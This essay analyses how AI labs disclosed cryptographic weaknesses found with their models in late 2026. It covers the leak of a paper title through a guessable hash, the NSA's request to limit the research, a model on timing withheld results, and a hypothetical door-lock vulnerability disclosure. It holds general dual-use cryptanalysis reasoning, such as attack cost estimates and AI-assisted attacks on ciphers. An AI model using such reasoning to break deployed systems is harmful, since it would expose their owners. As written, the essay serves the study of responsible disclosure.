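On 1 June, after André Schrottenloher had rebuilt circuits of similar size from published papers, Gidney argued against repeating the experiment. He says that announcing a secret attracts people to it. Quantum computing is a small field, so outside attention could multiply the number of people working on a problem by 100, and Google's paper led directly to the open competition to improve the circuits. Gidney also thinks that knowing a solution exists is sometimes enough to find it. George Dantzig, for example, solved two open problems in statistics because he thought they were homework. Criminals could also learn from a zero-knowledge proof whom to threaten. Gidney writes that in a world with working quantum computers, it would be "idiotic" to prove that you alone had a drastically better attack.

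These objections apply almost as well to publishing a theorem without its proof. Gidney concludes that "we should just publish openly", which seems right for Google's circuits. Nobody can use them until someone builds a large quantum computer, so the secret had to last for years to be worth keeping, but it lasted only two months. Others were already close. Han Luo and four colleagues posted their own compact design for the division step only days after Google's announcement, too soon for the announcement to have inspired it.

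The conclusion is less convincing for an attack that runs on ordinary computers, because two months of secrecy could prevent thefts if the owners of the vulnerable systems used the time to replace them.

### How the lattice paper leaked

News of Anthropic's lattice papers emerged gradually in November 2026, while outside cryptographers were still reviewing them. On 25 November the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that OpenAI, Anthropic or both were almost certainly holding back cryptographic "bombshells". CryptoPotato's *Scott Aaronson Is ‘Virtually Certain’ OpenAI or Anthropic Has Cryptography ‘Bombshells’* reports that Aaronson had heard of a fast factoring algorithm. Charles Guillemet of Ledger, which makes cryptocurrency storage devices, had heard of three breakthroughs, affecting factoring, elliptic curves and structured lattices. *Nature* ran a story the next day.

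In *Every call* on 27 November, Aaronson (2026) separated what was known from what was rumoured. Aaronson had specific information that the labs would soon release a major theoretical result that put no current system in imminent danger, but the stories of worse attacks were unconfirmed. Two days later, Weis posted only the name of the new Cryptography Incident Review Group. The group's website gave advice on disclosing a break, and its list of statements had one entry, "Forthcoming statement". Weis then had to explain that the post wasn't an announcement.

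The same day, Charles Hoskinson, whom Anthropic had briefed, posted a hash of the main paper's title so that he could later prove he had known it. A hash function can't be run backwards, but people can guess titles and compare their hashes with the one he posted. According to Aaronson (2026) in *Now It Can Be Told*, Michael DeBono had found the title by 7:10 the next morning, with help from two AI models, "basically just by guessing every plausible thing it could be".

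There can be few enough plausible titles for a computer to try them all. If a title has ten places with ten likely wordings for each, there are 10 billion possibilities, and a computer that checks 10 million hashes a second can try them all in about 17 minutes. Hoskinson could have prevented such a search by adding 128 random bits to the title before hashing it and keeping them secret until later, which would have multiplied the number of guesses needed by 2¹²⁸.

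The title gave away that the attack needed a quantum computer, roughly how fast the attack was, and which lattices it applied to. This did little harm because Anthropic published the papers that evening.

### Who caused the panic

Many people were angry about the wait once they could read the papers and saw that nothing in use was threatened. Elliot Glazer, whom thezvi quotes, wrote that Anthropic and everyone who had kept the secret had "caused unnecessary panic". Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had received a draft, asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" and left it to "random folks like me" to reassure owners of cryptocurrency. The Block reports his comments and those of Mert Mumtaz, the head of a cryptocurrency company, who called the affair a "nothingburger". Aaronson didn't understand why Anthropic hadn't released the paper when the rumours began. Knodel puts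 more of the blame on commentators, who could have waited for the disclosure.

The critics are right that this delay protected nobody. It gave experts two weeks to assess the result, which was useful, but no owner of a vulnerable system needed the time. Anthropic could also have announced much earlier that the paper endangered no system in use.

But a company that also holds dangerous results has a reason not to release harmless ones immediately. If it did, outsiders could infer from any delay that it had found something dangerous. A fixed wait of 30 days for every cryptographic result would avoid this, on the same principle as the database censor's extra refusals. Rumours would presumably still spread during the 30 days. Aaronson's defence was that he had "refused to lie" when readers asked, and a secret that many people know will eventually reach someone else who refuses to lie about it.

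Anthropic had also found something else, and an early reassurance about the lattice paper would also have led people to ask what other findings the company had.

### Weaknesses without details

On 2 December the National Security Agency announced that leading AI companies had told it of "recent discoveries that impact the security" of some encryption systems, WSOC-TV reports. These discoveries were separate from the lattice papers. Hindustan Times' *Are AI models putting cryptography at risk?*, published the same day, traced the rumours to the lattice result, the only one that outsiders could read. People who had dismissed the whole scare because of that paper were wrong to rule out other discoveries.

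Without details, outsiders couldn't tell real claims from invented ones. On 4 December Martin Shkreli spread a hoax about a proof that P = BQP, which would mean that ordinary computers could quickly do anything that quantum computers can, including factoring. OpenAI's Mark Chen denied it. The denial helped, but if a company denies every false rumour, its silence about a true one will confirm it.

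The next day, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed in their joint statement that they had separately made the discoveries behind the NSA's announcement. They had reported them promptly to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They had also restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They withheld their methods and their "exact discovery timelines". Dates might help an attacker estimate how long the search took and which models were available for it.

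By then newspapers were reporting that the NSA had tried to slow the work down, but they disagreed about what it had asked for. *The New York Times* described a request to suspend the work altogether. According to Khaleej Times, the NSA did not immediately answer AFP's questions about this. The *Financial Times*, as summarised in HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, described a request to continue such work only through tightly defined teams that coordinated with the agency.

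Axios reported that Google had also received a request and that nobody knew which companies had complied. *NSA'nın yapay zeka şirketlerinden şifrelemede geçici durdurma istediği belirtildi* summarizes the Axios report as saying that the three companies had told officials their models were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could threaten encryption. The companies had not yet broken existing systems but thought they might be close, given enough computing power.

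Confining the research to small teams would make leaks less likely and still let defenders learn of new attacks early. Stopping the research would give up that early warning and let anyone who ignored the request get ahead. The request also shows how hard it is to hide when a discovery was made. According to the *Financial Times*, the NSA made the request in response to a discovery and before the rumours started, so at least one discovery must be older than 25 November.

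### What a delay is worth

The main argument for withholding an attack is that people need years to replace the systems it breaks. For example, if owners take six years after a warning to replace a cipher, at a steady rate, and the finder publishes the method at once, the average system is open to attack for three years.

Now suppose the finder gives the same warning but withholds the method, and somebody else discovers and publishes it two years later. A third of the systems are safe by then. Averaged over all the systems, including those, the time open to attack is

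(6 − 2)² ÷ (2 × 6) = 1.33 years.

Keeping the result secret for the first third of the replacement period removes more than half of the exposure, because most systems are still vulnerable in the early years.

This assumes that owners respond as quickly to a warning they can't check as they would to the published method. If they are sceptical and take nine years, the average becomes (9 − 2)² ÷ (2 × 9), or 2.72 years, which is hardly better than publishing at once. If nothing is released, nobody starts replacing anything, so owners still face three years of exposure when the method comes out two years later. If a thief finds the method and tells nobody, the exposure lasts until someone notices.

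Much therefore depends on whether a warning without details persuades people. The early evidence is mixed. Cloudflare and the two AI companies brought their own migrations forward, but governments kept their deadlines. Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, told reporters only that the existing dates "must, should be hit now".

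Delaying release can't protect some targets, however long the delay. Babbush and Neven raise the problem of abandoned cryptocurrency. Someone who has lost the key to their coins can't move them to a safer system, so those coins will be as exposed in ten years as they are today.

### The case against withholding

Secrecy also means fewer people check the result. Yilei Chen's lattice paper was public, and readers found its mistake in eight days. If the work behind the weaknesses announced in December contains a similar mistake, only a small group can find it, and everyone else may be hurrying to respond to weaknesses that don't exist. In this case hurrying would still do some good, because quantum computers threaten the same systems.

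The Cryptography Incident Review Group wants AI companies to share their findings with cryptographers, including what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent. Reports of failed attacks would help people choose a replacement for a broken system, while attackers would learn mostly where not to look. But a company couldn't safely list only nineteen of the twenty main systems as having resisted, because the omission would suggest that the twentieth was vulnerable.

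The companies' statement cites *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026), an essay by a Turing Award winner who co-founded a company that sells encryption products. Goldwasser calls responsible disclosure essential when a result could threaten deployed systems. She treats slowing research differently, because nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay within national borders or a handful of laboratories.

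OpenAI and Anthropic use that point to defend their continued research, but it also limits what they can gain by withholding results. If their adversaries would find the same weaknesses next month, secrecy delays them by only a month. Continuing the research while withholding the results makes sense only if the companies expect owners to have time to replace a good share of the vulnerable systems before others find the weaknesses. The companies haven't said how long they expect others to take.

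### What two discoveries imply

Both companies found weaknesses, which suggests that others can too. The strength of this evidence depends on whether they found the same weaknesses, which they left out of their statement.

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a pond by marking the ones they catch, releasing them, and seeing how many of a later catch have marks. The same method works for weaknesses found by two laboratories. Suppose the first found six and the second found four, with three in common. The second found half of the first one's six, so its four are probably about half of all the weaknesses, which makes about eight in total. Together the laboratories know seven of them. If they had only one in common, the same reasoning would give a total of 24, of which they would know nine.

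If the overlap is large, a third laboratory would probably find the same weaknesses, so secrecy wouldn't last long, but few others would remain undiscovered. If it is small, each secret might last longer, but many more weaknesses would remain undiscovered, so hiding the known ones would protect people much less than replacing the cipher. The method assumes that all weaknesses are equally easy to find and that the searches are independent. Models trained on the same papers probably find the same weaknesses, which would make the overlap too large and the estimated total too low. US officials have seen both companies' findings and could do this calculation.

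An attacker doesn't have to find the same method. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) reports that a separate team used GPT-5.6 to attack HAWK by a different mathematical route from Claude's. But two leading laboratories with similar unreleased models are about the most likely pair to make the same discovery. A criminal with last year's public model may need much longer, so the coincidence in December is better evidence that rediscovery is possible than of how soon it will happen.

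### Forty million door locks

In a hypothetical case, a company's theorem prover finds a faster way to compute discrete logarithms on elliptic curves with a certain symmetry. The company checks which products use such curves and finds one, an electronic door lock with 40 million units in use. Each lock has its own key, and the manufacturer signs updates for all the locks with a single key.

The company first confirms that the method works on a much smaller curve and estimates the cost at full size. An attack would take 2⁷⁰ steps. At a billion steps a second, that is about 37,000 core-years, or $3.7 million at $100 per core-year. This is too much to spend on burgling one flat, but breaking the update key costs the same and would let an attacker open every lock.

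Next the company asks who can repair the damage and how long they need. The manufacturer can send 30 million connected locks an update that makes them accept only hash-based signatures. It has to sign the update with the old key, so the update must go out before anyone else can forge that signature. This is a strong reason not to publish yet. The other 10 million locks are offline, so technicians have to visit them, at a rate of up to 500,000 a month.

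The company then tests how easily others could find the attack. It gives the best public model the lock's specification, but not the new theorem, and asks for an attack 50 times. No attempt succeeds. It then repeats the test with possible public warnings added to the instructions. The model finds the attack in 12 of 50 attempts with a warning that the lock's curve has a mathematical weakness, but only once with a warning that owners should install an urgent security update.

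The company therefore gives the manufacturer the full method in private, tells the national cybersecurity agency, and says nothing in public about curves. It doesn't produce a zero-knowledge proof, because only the manufacturer needs convincing and it can check the method itself. The manufacturer updates the connected locks within three months, then asks owners of the other locks to book a technician.

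The company also sets a publication date twelve months after that request. By then technicians will have reached 6 million of the offline locks. Waiting for the other 4 million would take eight more months, during which other manufacturers couldn't check whether their own products use curves with the same symmetry. The company repeats its search with each new public model, and will publish early if a model finds the attack without a hint or somebody else posts it. It will publish the theorem, the proof and the test on the small curve, but withhold the program it wrote for the lock's own curve, which other manufacturers don't need.
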